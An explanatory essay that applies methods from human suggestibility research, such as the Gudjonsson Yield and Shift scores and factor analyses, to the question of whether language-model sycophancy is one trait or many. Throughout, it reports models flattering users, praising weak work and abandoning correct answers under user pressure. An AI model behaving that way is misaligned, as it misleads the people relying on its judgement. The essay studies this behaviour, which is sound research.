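# Is Compliance in Language Models One General Trait or Many Specific Ones? Methods and Evidence from Human Suggestibility Research

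## Compliance, suggestibility and what it means to call them a trait

Language models sometimes go along with their users when they should not. They accept false premises, give up correct answers when a user objects, praise weak work and carry out requests they should have questioned first. Researchers mostly test these behaviours one at a time, so it is unclear whether a model prone to one is also prone to the others. Psychologists have long asked the same question about people.

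In an invented case, a user tells a model that 12 + 9 = 5,400,000 and adds that this looks right. The model rejects the claim and gives 21. The same user then pastes in a poor essay on a moral question, and the model calls it thoughtful. Neither "compliant" nor "firm" seems to describe the model's behavior across both exchanges.

Published tests have covered both halves of the case. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used sums of this kind, creating false totals by multiplying the true total of two small numbers by a random factor of at least 100,000. Models could easily detect the error, so any agreement would come from the user's opinion rather than bad arithmetic. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much praise a user's contribution warranted, given its quality and the user's likely ability, and counted anything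 beyond that as excess. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its moral-reasoning responses, 1.3% of those in economics and 0.3% of those in chemistry. One user had justified a moral choice with little more than "being there seems better than walking away", and the model called the answer "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

### The terms

A suggestion is a message that influences someone. Suggestibility is the tendency to accept suggestions, report them or act on them. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* credits the psychologist Hilgard with adding that the word refers to differences between individuals under comparable circumstances, so calling someone suggestible compares them with others.

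Much of the relevant human research concerns interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to go along with leading questions or change answers under pressure during questioning. The Gudjonsson test counts the leading questions a person gives in to (Yield) and the answers that change after criticism (Shift). In *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024) distinguish suggestibility, in which a person comes to accept the message, from compliance, in which a person goes along with a claim or request for some immediate gain and need not believe it. The gain is typically pleasing the questioner or avoiding a confrontation. The two are hard to separate in practice because some people who give in to a leading question may only be complying.

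Acceptance, which psychologists also call internalisation, means coming to treat the suggested content as true. One way to test for it in people is to wait a week and check whether false details from the leading questions appear in their own account of events. A model's reply of "you are right" shows only outward compliance. Testing for acceptance requires a further check, such as asking about the same fact again after the pressure has stopped.

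In writing about AI, "compliance" often means carrying out a request. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) uses "harmful instruction compliance" to mean that a model does the harmful thing somebody asked for. Most compliance in this sense is what the user wants, as when a model translates a letter on request. Only the cases where the model had reason to object are evidence about whether it is too compliant.

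AI researchers have their own term, sycophancy, for a model's excessive agreement with, deference to or praise of its user, but they disagree about its boundaries. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate praise from agreement, because a model can contradict a user and flatter them in the same reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes two benchmarks that divide the behaviour differently. SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes position under sustained pressure, while ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. A model's score on one test therefore need not match its score on another.

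### Three hypotheses

The simplest account is that compliance is a single general tendency. Some models would be more compliant than others, and the same models would score high whether the test involved accepting false sums, praising bad essays or going along with dubious requests. A developer who knew a model's score on one such test could then make a fair guess at its scores on the others.

Alternatively, compliance could be several separate tendencies. Yielding on facts might be one and overpraising another, and models would rank differently on each. The ranking on facts would stay much the same if the tester wrote new factual questions, but it would be little help in predicting which models overpraise.

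In a third account, each respondent has a stable profile, yielding in particular situations but not in others, and doing so again when those situations recur. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives a possible example, measuring how often models abandoned answers that were initially correct. A Llama model gave way often in every language, a Qwen model mostly in English, and a GPT model hardly at all. The Llama and GPT results fit a general tendency well enough, but Qwen's do not, because its apparent compliance depends on the language of the conversation.

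Better evidence that such profiles can exist comes from a task unrelated to compliance. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how concrete each word is. They collected every rating five times so that they could separate a model's general tendency to give high ratings from its particular reactions to particular words, and both from noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across scales. Word ratings cannot show whether models also have stable reactions to particular kinds of pressure, but the same method would apply to that question.

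These accounts are compatible, because a model could have both a weak general tendency to comply and strong quirks in particular situations. The useful question would then be how much each contributes to its compliance.

### Ordering and average level

A trait concerns the ordering of respondents, who can rank in the same order in two domains (classes of subject matter or request) even when the average levels are very different. The gap between 41.9% and 0.3% in the praise figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore not evidence against a general tendency. Two invented sets of three models illustrate this.

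Same order in both domains:

| Model | Factual yielding | Overpraise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 20% | 60% |

Opposite order:

| Model | Factual yielding | Overpraise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 20% | 60% |

The bottom rows of both tables show the same averages, with overpraise three times as common as factual yielding. In the upper table, the model that yields least on facts also overpraises least, as we would expect if compliance were a general tendency, but in the lower table that model overpraises most.

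We can quantify this difference with a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from +1, when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, to −1, when they lie exactly on a falling one. A correlation of 0 means that a straight line does not help predict one set from the other. The correlation is +1 in the upper table and −1 in the lower. The 40-point gap between the domains does not affect it, because each score enters the calculation only as a distance from its own column's average.

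Model A in the upper table behaves much like the model in the opening case. It resists nine false claims in ten and overpraises half the time. Looked at alone it seems inconsistent, but among its peers it is the least compliant model in both domains. The opening case is therefore compatible with a general tendency, and no amount of further testing on that one model would show whether there is one. (Three models would not show it either, since three unrelated scores fall into the same order one time in six by luck.)

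Vennemeyer and colleagues also compared replies to a user's bare statement with replies to the same statement followed by "What do you think?" Adding the question raised the rate of overpraise in all four models, from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4, 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude, 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen and 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 and Claude swapped places, as did Qwen and DeepSeek, but the first pair stayed well below the second. The correlation between the two sets of rates is about 0.9. The rates therefore rose considerably while the broad ordering stayed the same, but this evidence covers only one kind of behaviour, two prompts and four models.

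Psychologists distinguish this stability of ordering from the stability of one individual's own profile. *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), which measured the personal values that models express, illustrates the difference with two people. Rank-order stability concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, while ipsative stability, meaning stability within the individual, concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. All the invented models above overpraise more than they yield on facts, so they share a profile even where their ordering reverses. A profile that every model shares reflects the domains. Profiles are evidence of individuality only where they differ between models and keep differing when the test is repeated.

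### Reliability and general factors

Among 454 Italian schoolchildren, Gudjonsson and colleagues found that scores on a compliance questionnaire correlated 0.50 with the number of leading questions a child gave in to and 0.12 with the false details the child recalled a week later. A straight-line prediction from the questionnaire therefore accounts for 25% of the variation in the first measure and about 1.5% in the second, which are the squares of the correlations. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* found no significant correlation between compliance and the delayed measure, which supports treating compliance and acceptance as separate, at least in people.

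Correlations are low partly because tests are imperfectly reliable. The more reliable a test is, the more closely respondents keep their relative standing when they retake it. Testers estimate reliability by repeating the test or by checking whether its items agree, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items correlate more strongly. The children's compliance questionnaire had an alpha of 0.73, and an adult version gave a correlation of 0.88 between two sittings one to three months apart. If the errors in two tests are random and unrelated, the correlation between the tests cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The leading questions had an alpha of 0.82, so the ceiling was about 0.77, and the observed 0.50 should be compared with that rather than with 1. A low correlation between two short, noisy tests of a model may also mean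 only that the tests are noisy.

High reliability, however, does not show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Such questionnaires pair items like "I worry about things" with opposites like "I keep my cool", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. But models that agreed more with one also agreed more with the other, and five models gave the same number to every item. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% among people. On tests whose items were all worded in the same direction, this tendency produced excellent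 reliability.

A compliance test has the same weakness if yielding always means answering "yes", because a model that says yes to everything will look suggestible. Wording some items so that the user pushes for a "no" would separate suggestibility from a habit of saying yes.

When scores on many tests all correlate with one another, researchers often infer a general factor, a common source of variation that would make the scores rise and fall together. Each respondent then gets one number that partly predicts every score. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, ran a closely related analysis on 50 models and 45 questionnaires covering personality, emotion, values and other topics. A single component, a weighted sum of the scores, captured 47.1% of the variation between models, and the next largest captured 12.0%. This common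 pattern is strong but hard to interpret. Plisiecki and colleagues traced it partly to how readily models claim inner experiences and partly to how far they give socially desirable answers, but most of the questionnaires were designed to measure other things. If researchers found a general factor in compliance scores, they would likewise still need to check whether it measured compliance.

### Correlations across responses and across models

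Every correlation so far compares different respondents. A researcher could instead collect a thousand replies from a single model and check whether the replies that accept a false claim also tend to overpraise. This can give the opposite answer to a comparison across respondents.

A correlation found across people sometimes also holds within one person over time. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a growing child gains height and weight together, as *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* points out. But Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, note that faster people are often more accurate, while any one person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes.

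In language models, the correlation between praising users and yielding to them could be negative within one model but positive across models. If a model softens its corrections with compliments, it would praise more when it disagrees, and the correlation within its replies would be negative. If some developers also train harder for user approval than others, and this raises both behaviours, the correlation across models would be positive. Both correlations would be correct, but only the second concerns a trait on which models differ.

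A correlation within one model cannot stand in for a comparison between models, as figures from Shah and colleagues show. They had 13 small models play 275 characters each, asked the model to rate each character's agreeableness, and measured how often the model, in character, endorsed a user's opinion. Within a single model, the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy across characters ranged from 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B to −0.48 for GPT-OSS 20B, and was −0.29 for Yi 6B. Across the 13 models' averages, however, the correlation is about +0.7, with Yi 6B near the top on both measures. The +0.7 is weak evidence about agreeableness itself, because the three models with the highest average ratings gave almost the same rating to every character.

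### What counts as the respondent

Researchers who test language models must choose what counts as one respondent, a question that rarely arises when psychologists test people. The respondent may be the trained weights, the numbers that training fixes and every copy of the model shares. It may be the weights together with a system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation. Or it may be a persona, a character the model adopts. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for a narrower option, a virtual entity tied to one conversation's thread of memory.

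Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent in its default state, reasoning that default behaviour matters most in actual use, and they left open what a "model individual" is. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt samples one member. They tried both views, partly because, without personas or some other way to induce variation, the answers varied too little for the usual statistics to work.

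Adding personas solves that problem, but personas built from one model are not independent respondents. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) changed only the system prompt to make objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic assistants from GPT-5.4-mini, and kept the unprompted model as a baseline. Counting these as four respondents would probably produce a strong correlation between factual yielding and overpraise, because an instruction to support the user and avoid criticism should raise both. That correlation would show that one instruction can change both behaviours, but not whether separately trained models that differ in one also differ in the other.

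Personas are also less stable than their descriptions suggest. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small models on questionnaires. On many items, changes that should not matter, such as rewording the instructions or relabelling the answer options, accounted for more of the explained variation than switching personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted away from its usual assistant character while talking with a simulated user in distress. Tests given early and late in a conversation may therefore not measure quite the same persona.

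The sensible choice depends on the use. A company deciding which product to deploy should test the weights together with the system prompt it intends to run. Someone asking whether training produces a general tendency to comply needs separately trained models. Thirteen models playing 275 characters give 3,575 rows of data but only thirteen respondents for that question, and effectively fewer if several come from the same family and share much of their training.

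## How the Gudjonsson test measures yielding and shifting

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale in 1984 to measure how easily a person gives way under questioning. In one sitting, people answer leading questions and are then criticized. The Yield score measures their response to the leading questions, and the Shift score measures their response to the criticism. Researchers can therefore check whether people who give way to leading questions also give way to criticism.

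### The procedure

The scale has two versions, GSS 1 and GSS 2, which follow the same steps with different stories. In GSS 1, assailants attack a woman on holiday in Spain and take her handbag. In GSS 2, a couple save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident.

Testers present the scale as a test of memory. The person listens to the story and repeats everything they remember, earning a point for each correct detail, up to 40. After about 50 minutes of other tasks, they recall the story again, and the tester asks 20 questions about it. Five of the questions are neutral. The other 15 are leading, and every answer they suggest is wrong. Ten of these prompt the person to agree with something the story did not say ("Did the woman's glasses break in the struggle?", when the story mentioned no glasses). The other five offer two wrong alternatives, such as whether the assailants were tall or short.

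The tester then says firmly, "You have made a number of errors", and adds that the person must go through the questions again and try to be more accurate. The tester says this to everyone, however well they did, and then repeats all 20 questions.

Researchers sometimes alter the timing. In *Shortened Versions of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale Meet the Standards*, Smeets, Leppink and colleagues (2009) found that shorter procedures gave scores no different from those of the standard one. In their study of Italian schoolchildren, Gudjonsson and colleagues moved the second recall to a week after the questions.

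### The scores

Yield 1 is the number of leading questions, out of 15, on which the person goes along with the suggestion in the first round. Yield 2 is the same count in the second round, after the criticism. Shift is the number of answers, out of all 20, that clearly change between the rounds, in any direction. Total suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift, with a maximum of 35.

Suppose person A accepts five suggestions in the first round, for a Yield 1 of 5. After the criticism, A accepts four suggestions they had resisted, rejects one they had accepted, and changes their answer to one neutral question. Yield 2 is then 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Shift counts all six changes, so Total, which is Yield 1 plus Shift, is 5 + 6 = 11. Person B also has a Yield 1 of 5, but responds to the criticism by thinking harder and rejects all five suggestions they had accepted.

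| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Resisted suggestions now accepted | 4 | 0 |
| Accepted suggestions now rejected | 1 | 5 |
| Neutral answers changed | 1 | 1 |
| Yield 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Shift | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

A and B have the same Shift and the same Total, although A ends up accepting eight false suggestions and B none. People like B do exist. Gudjonsson and colleagues note that criticism usually increases yielding but sometimes leads people to cope more deliberately and yield less. A high Shift score therefore means that a person changed many answers after criticism. Comparing Yield 2 with Yield 1 is necessary to find out whether the answers changed towards the suggestions.

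### Uncertainty, trust and expectation

The Gudjonsson and Clark model, proposed in 1986, is a theory of why people give way. *Measuring Interrogative Suggestibility* (Bain, 2002) describes the three conditions it requires. The person must be uncertain of the right answer, since someone who is sure that the story had no glasses in it has no reason to accept that they broke. The person must also trust that the interviewer's questions contain no trick. Finally, the person must expect to be able to answer, so that "I don't know" feels like a failure. Gudjonsson and Clark thought that most people would be suggestible if all three conditions held.

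Criticism affects the same conditions. A person who rejects it carries on as before, or becomes more suspicious and harder to mislead. A person who accepts it becomes less certain, and probably more anxious, and starts looking to the interviewer for cues. Criticizing a whole set of answers should have more effect than criticizing one, because the person cannot tell which answers to correct.

On this theory, yielding depends on both the person and the situation. People differ in how well they remember, how suspicious they are and how willing they are to admit ignorance. But an interviewer can also make the same person more or less certain, or more or less trusting, by asking harder questions or behaving differently. A score describes how somebody responded to one interviewer asking about one story, and how far it applies to other interviewers and stories is an open question.

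Bain tested whether the interviewer's manner affects scores by giving GSS 1 in either a friendly or an abrupt way. Adults who met the abrupt interviewer scored higher on two of the measures taken after the criticism. Bain expected an even larger increase in adolescents, but their scores were lower with the abrupt interviewer, significantly so for Yield 2. The theory is compatible with both results, because an abrupt manner might make one person less certain, which raises scores, and another less trusting, which lowers them. But it did not predict which effect would be stronger in which group.

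*Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited* (Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment in which warning people about misleading questions reduced Yield. The warning also reduced Shift when the interviewer was abrupt, but increased it when the interviewer was friendly.

### How much of the score is memory

If uncertainty makes people yield, people who have forgotten the story should yield more. In a sample of 145 Polish adults, Polczyk and colleagues found that immediate recall had a correlation of −0.42 with Yield and −0.24 with Shift. Recall therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in Yield and 6% in Shift. Someone with a high Yield score may give way easily or may have a poor memory for stories.

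The pattern is less clear in young children. *Interrogative suggestibility in children and its relationship with memory and vocabulary* covered 160 children aged 6, 8, 10 and 12. Children with poorer memory tended to have higher total suggestibility in the three older groups, but the researchers found no significant correlation among the six-year-olds. With only 40 children in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

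Making the story very easy to remember would reduce the influence of memory, but if almost nobody yields as a result, the test cannot tell people apart. In *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (2021), for example, 560 students read the GSS 1 story on a screen, with no time limit, and answered multiple-choice questions whose options included "I do not know". They yielded unusually rarely, and everyone scored the same on one leading question. The reliability of Yield 1 (Cronbach's alpha) was only 0.43, compared with 0.77 in Gudjonsson's original sample. The visible options may also have reduced yielding by reminding people that they could refuse both of the answers offered.

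Another option is to keep the story hard and compare people who recalled about the same amount. Researchers who use Yield to measure giving way, in people or in language models, need a check like this on what the respondent knew beforehand.

### Whether Yield and Shift are separate

Gudjonsson's original evidence that Yield and Shift are distinct came from factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together. In analyses published in 1984, with 195 people, and 1992, with 129, Yield and Shift items fell on different factors. However, Gudjonsson used Varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. The analyses could therefore separate the two groups of items, but they could not show how closely people's tendencies to yield and shift were related.

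The correlation between Yield 1 and Shift is more informative. Both scores are unreliable, which limits how strongly they can correlate. Dividing the observed correlation by that limit gives a rough estimate of what the correlation would be if both scores were perfectly reliable.

| Sample | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample, men | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
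| Original sample, women | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| German students, online | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Italian children, 10–12 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Italian children, 13–15 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

(The Italian correlations follow from the published standard deviations. Total is the sum of Yield 1 and Shift, so the amount by which its variance exceeds their combined variance shows how far the two rise and fall together. The ceilings use the reliabilities of each whole sample.)

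All five correlations are positive and none is large. People who yield to leading questions are somewhat more likely than others to change their answers under criticism, but one score predicts the other poorly. The German correlation looks as modest as the rest, but it is compatible with a fairly close relationship once we allow for the poor reliability of Yield 1.

Shift correlates more strongly with Yield 2 (0.40 for men and 0.42 for women in the original sample, and 0.71 among the German students) than with Yield 1. This is partly because Yield 2 and Shift count some of the same answers. Every suggestion that a person first accepts after the criticism adds one point to each. The German correlation even exceeds the ceiling of 0.65 set by the scores' reliabilities. This can happen only because the ceiling assumes unrelated errors, and scores that count the same answers share their errors.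 Yield 1 and Shift also share first-round answers. A careless "yes" that the person later corrects adds to both, which raises their correlation, but a person who has already accepted all 15 suggestions has none left to accept, which lowers it. The corrected estimates in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

The German researchers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a structure chosen in advance fits the data, and concluded that it supported Yield and Shift as two factors. But they analysed Yield 1, Yield 2 and Shift in three separate models, partly because the scores depend on one another. They found two factors within each Yield score, one for leading questions and one for neutral questions. A single factor fitted Shift well, but they did not model Yield and Shift together to test whether one factor or two fitted better.

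Some experiments suggest that criticism and leading questions act through partly different processes. Gudjonsson and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Morgan and others, who tested people before and after highly stressful mock interrogations in a military setting. The stress raised Shift but not Yield 1. In Bain's study, an abrupt interviewer likewise affected adults' scores after the criticism. But these results concern average scores, and a situation can raise everyone's Shift without changing who shifts most.

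### Doubts about Shift

Researchers usually assume that Shift mainly reflects acceptance of the criticism, but people may also change their answers just because they hear the same question twice. To separate these causes, researchers need a comparison group that hears the questions again without criticism. *The relative influence of leading questions and negative feedback on response change* (Baxter, Charles and colleagues, 2012) includes such a comparison for GSS 2, with four conditions that combine negative or neutral feedback with leading or non-leading questions. Because the questions vary as well as the feedback, the design can also test whether leading questions themselves contribute to Shift.

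Polczyk and colleagues found evidence that the leading questions affect Shift. In three experiments, they compared the standard questions with a milder set that contained no false alternatives and put the other suggestions more gently. The story and the criticism stayed the same, but the milder questions reduced Shift each time. In the second experiment, for example, people changed an average of 4.0 answers with the milder questions, compared with 5.4 with the standard ones. The researchers suggest that the harsher standard questions leave people less certain, so the criticism has more effect. If so, Shift partly measures the effect of the leading questions and is not a pure measure of resistance to criticism.

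The same Shift score may also mean somewhat different things in different groups. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* found that the individual Shift items related to their common factor differently in men and women, and differently at the universities of Kiel and Bonn, although average scores did not differ significantly between these groups.

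Polczyk and colleagues recommend leaving out Total, except in clinical work, because they consider Yield and Shift different phenomena. They cite a case where a personality trait correlated significantly with Total but with neither of its parts. The example of A and B gives another reason, since two people who responded to criticism in opposite ways can both have a Total of 11.

### The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale

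Gudjonsson also developed the compliance questionnaire that the Italian children completed. Respondents mark 20 statements about themselves, such as "I give in easily when I am pressured", as true or false. Other statements are about unease with people in authority, avoiding confrontation and trying to please. The score is the number of compliant answers.

On 17 of the compliance scale's 20 items, "true" is the compliant answer, so a person who marked everything true would look very compliant. The suggestibility scale has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because ten of its leading questions invite a "yes". A 1990 study by Gudjonsson of people referred by courts makes this less of a concern. In that study, compliance and suggestibility loaded on the same factor, and a general habit of agreeing loaded on a different one.

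The questionnaire may not measure a single thing. Gudjonsson's original analysis, of 164 people, found one factor for difficulty in coping with pressure, one for eagerness to please, and a small third factor that was hard to interpret. Drake and Egan (2015), in *Investigating gender differences in the factor structure of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale*, found that this structure fitted the answers of 691 university staff and students poorly. Three factors fitted the men's answers best, four fitted the women's, and only the first factor was broadly similar in both. Even self-reported compliance seems to have several parts, and these seem to differ between groups.

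If Shift reflects social pressure and Yield reflects uncertainty, compliance scores should be more closely related to Shift. Three samples give three different answers.

| Sample | Yield 1 | Yield 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 adults, original study | 0.40 | not given | 0.53 |
| 454 Italian children | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 145 Polish adults | 0.04 | not scored | 0.03 |

The results from the original adults fit the prediction, but the children's results show the opposite pattern. Gudjonsson and colleagues suggest that Shift may be a more complicated measure in children, because criticism can make them either yield more or cope better.

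Yield 2 correlated 0.35 with compliance among children aged 13 to 15, but only 0.13 among those aged 10 to 12. The lower correlation may result from an error in the data or the table. An error seems likely because the published standard deviation of Yield 2 in the younger group is 7.24, on a scale from 0 to 15. A spread that wide would require nearly every child to have accepted either all of the suggestions or none, but the same children's Yield 1 scores had a standard deviation of 3.43.

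The Polish correlations, from Polczyk and colleagues, are practically zero. With 145 people, the 95% confidence intervals reach only to about 0.2, so chance alone does not explain the gap between these results and the 0.40 and 0.53 of the original study. The questionnaire was also reliable in this sample, with an alpha of 0.95, so poor reliability does not explain the gap either. Differences in translation, setting or participants may be responsible, but nobody has shown which. At present, self-reported compliance does not reliably predict how people will behave on the suggestibility scale.

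### Whether people believe the suggestions they accept

Yield counts both suggestions that people believe and suggestions they merely go along with. The week-long delay in the Italian study was one way to separate them. The children accepted about half of the 15 suggestions in the first round, but a week later their own accounts contained an average of only 0.7 suggested details. The number of these details correlated 0.22 with Yield 1 and a non-significant 0.05 with Shift. These correlations fit the idea that leading questions sometimes change what a child believes, while criticism mostly changes what the child says. However, leaving out a suggestion doesn't show that a child had privately rejected it, because the children also left out most of the true story, recalling about 11 of its 40 details.

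Mastroberardino and Marucci devised a more direct check in 2013. After the usual procedure, they went through the questions again and asked people whether the relevant information had appeared in the story or in the questions, with "don't know" as a third option. They classed an accepted suggestion as internalised, meaning accepted as true, if the person attributed it to the story, and as compliant if the person attributed it to the questions. Polczyk and colleagues report that compliant answers reached about 12% for Yield and 13% for Shift, depending on the condition.

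Polczyk and colleagues used a version of this source-identification method in three experiments, with 195, 199 and 180 participants. They sorted each leading question by where the person said the detail came from, then calculated how often people accepted the suggestion and how often they changed their answer after the criticism.

| Where the person placed the detail | Accepted the suggestion | Changed the answer |
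|---|---|---|
| In the story (wrongly) | 78–86% | 20–23% |
| Did not know | 29–36% | 41–45% |
| Not in the story | 10–21% | 22–26% |

(Each range covers the three experiments, with the standard and milder questions combined.)

People yielded most when they believed that the suggested detail had been in the story. But they also yielded in 10–21% of the cases where they later said, correctly, that it had not. This is evidence against Gudjonsson's 2003 claim that people yield only when they fail to notice the discrepancy between the story and the question. The percentages do not show what share of all yielding happened in these cases, because that also depends on how often people gave each answer about whether a detail had been in the story.

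Shift followed a different pattern. People changed their answers most often when they did not know where the detail came from. This fits the Gudjonsson and Clark model well, since they should have been least certain of those answers.

In the first experiment, some participants were warned beforehand that certain questions might be misleading. The warning had the most effect when people knew that the suggested detail was not in the story, cutting yielding on the standard questions from 21% to 9%. When they believed the detail was in the story, yielding fell from 79% to 69%, which was not statistically significant. A warning can encourage people to act on a discrepancy they have noticed, but it helps much less when they have noticed none.

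One weakness of the method is that people answered the source questions last, after the experimenters had told them the study was about suggestibility. Some may only then have realised that a detail was missing from the story, or guessed that it was. Asking about sources before the leading questions would avoid this, but it would alert people to the trick, and Polczyk and colleagues think it might itself reduce yielding.

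A person may also give an answer that does not match their memory because they want to please the interviewer, or because they assume the interviewer knows better. Only the first is compliance without belief, because in the second case the person may well think the suggestion is true. In the Polish sample, scores on the compliance questionnaire did not predict these answers, as they should if a wish to please were the main reason. The correlation was 0.01 for accepting suggestions that people knew were not in the story, and 0.09 for changing answers in the same circumstances. Memory was a better predictor, and people who recalled more of the story were less likely to do either. Polczyk and colleagues suggest that a good memory gives people the confidence to rely on it, although they also cite a study by Dudek and Polczyk that found no link between distrust of one's own memory and interrogative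 suggestibility.

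## Whether people who yield on one test yield on others

Yielding and shifting are only modestly related, even though the Gudjonsson test measures both with the same questions about the same story. If people have a general tendency to give way, their scores should also correlate across tests that have much less in common, such as answering leading questions and judging the length of lines in a group. Psychologists have checked this by giving many tests to the same people and correlating the scores.

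### The first factor analyses

Eysenck and Furneaux published the first comprehensive factor analysis of suggestibility in 1945. They gave 12 tests to 60 army veterans with IQs of roughly 90 to 110, all patients in a hospital for "nervous disorders". The tests fell into two groups, each with its own factor.

Eysenck and Furneaux called the first factor primary suggestibility. It covered tests in which the experimenter openly and repeatedly suggests an effect, usually a movement. In the body sway test, for example, a person stands with closed eyes while the experimenter tells them they are falling. In the Chevreul pendulum test, the person holds a weight on a string while the experimenter says it will begin to swing.

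The second factor, secondary suggestibility, covered tests whose procedure only implies that there is something to perceive. In the progressive weights test, a person lifts a row of identical-looking boxes that get heavier at first and then all weigh the same. The score is how many differences the person reports between the equal boxes. In the odour test, some of the labelled bottles contain only water.

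*Suggestion and Suggestibility* (Tasso, 2004) reports an average correlation of 0.50 among the primary tests but only 0.15 among the secondary ones. The correlation between the two factors was 0.02. These results don't fit the idea that the secondary tests were just poor measures of the tendency behind the primary ones. If one tendency lay behind all 12 tests, tests from different groups should have had an average correlation of about 0.27 (the square root of 0.50 × 0.15), and the correlation between the two factors should have been close to 1.

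The secondary factor is doubtful. *Factor structure of suggestibility revisited* (Polczyk, 2016) reports that Evans reanalysed the original correlations in 1967 and could not recover the factor. By then, researchers had run seven similar analyses with new participants. Stukát ran three, Grimes, Duke, and Benton and Bandura ran one each, and Hammer, Evans and Bartlett ran the other one.

| Analysis | Participants | Measures | Result |
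|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, 1948 | 233 orphaned boys aged 8–15 | 16 | No clear factor |
| Benton and Bandura, 1953 | 50 students | 9 | No clear factor |
| Stukát, 1958 | 67 children, average age 8.6 | 21 | Primary factor, faint signs of others |
| Stukát, 1958 | 184 girls, average age 11 | 24 | Primary factor only |
| Stukát, 1958 | 90 adults | 17 | Primary factor, weak second factor |
| Duke, 1961 | 91 veterans in residential care | 10 | Primary factor, weak second factor |
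| Hammer, Evans and Bartlett, 1963 | 73 students | 13 | One factor for movement, one for vivid imagery |

Some version of the primary factor appeared in five of the seven studies, but the second factor was usually weak and its content varied. Stukát's adults, for example, showed weak signs of a factor for going along with other people's judgements, which is closer to compliance than to reporting a smell from plain water. None of the studies closely replicated the original, because the researchers changed both the tests and the kind of participant.

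Benton and Bandura's result is the hardest to explain away because six of their nine tests came from Eysenck and Furneaux. With 50 students, chance could easily hide correlations of 0.15 but would be unlikely to hide a whole group of correlations averaging 0.50.

### Nine tests on 110 students

None of these studies used a standardized test of interrogative suggestibility, because Gudjonsson had not yet published one. Tasso had 110 students complete nine behavioural tests, including the second version of Gudjonsson's scale. Tasso expected the tests to form three factors, with three tests in each. The first would include hypnosis, body sway and the pendulum. The second would include the odour test, progressive weights and a placebo test, in which students listened to white noise that supposedly boosted their energy. The third would be social influence, measured by conformity, persuasibility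 and interrogative suggestibility.

The conformity test followed the design of Solomon Asch's experiments. A student sat with three actors and said which of three lines matched a standard line. On 12 of the 18 trials, all three actors had just given the same wrong answer, and the score was the number of those trials on which the student repeated it.

In the persuasibility test, students read about an arson case and chose a prison sentence of one to ten years. They then learned that a judge had imposed nine and a half years, and chose again. Next, they read about a bomb threat and chose a sentence for that case. The score combined how much students changed their sentence in the first case after learning the judge's with how much their initial sentences differed between the two cases.

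The three social tests were weakly related. The correlation was 0.07 between conformity and persuasibility, 0.18 between conformity and interrogative suggestibility, and 0.23 between persuasibility and interrogative suggestibility. Only the last was statistically significant, and it means the two tests shared about 5% of their variation. The tests that had formed the primary factor in 1945 were no more closely related. Body sway had a correlation of 0.08 with the pendulum and 0.10 with hypnosis. Tasso concluded that the tests measured narrow reactions to particular situations rather than a disposition.

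Some of the tests were too crude to support such a firm conclusion. Body sway was tested in a single trial, scored 0, 1 or 2, and the odour test had only three bottles of water. The persuasibility score was also flawed, because a student who simply considered a bomb threat worse than arson would appear to have been persuaded.

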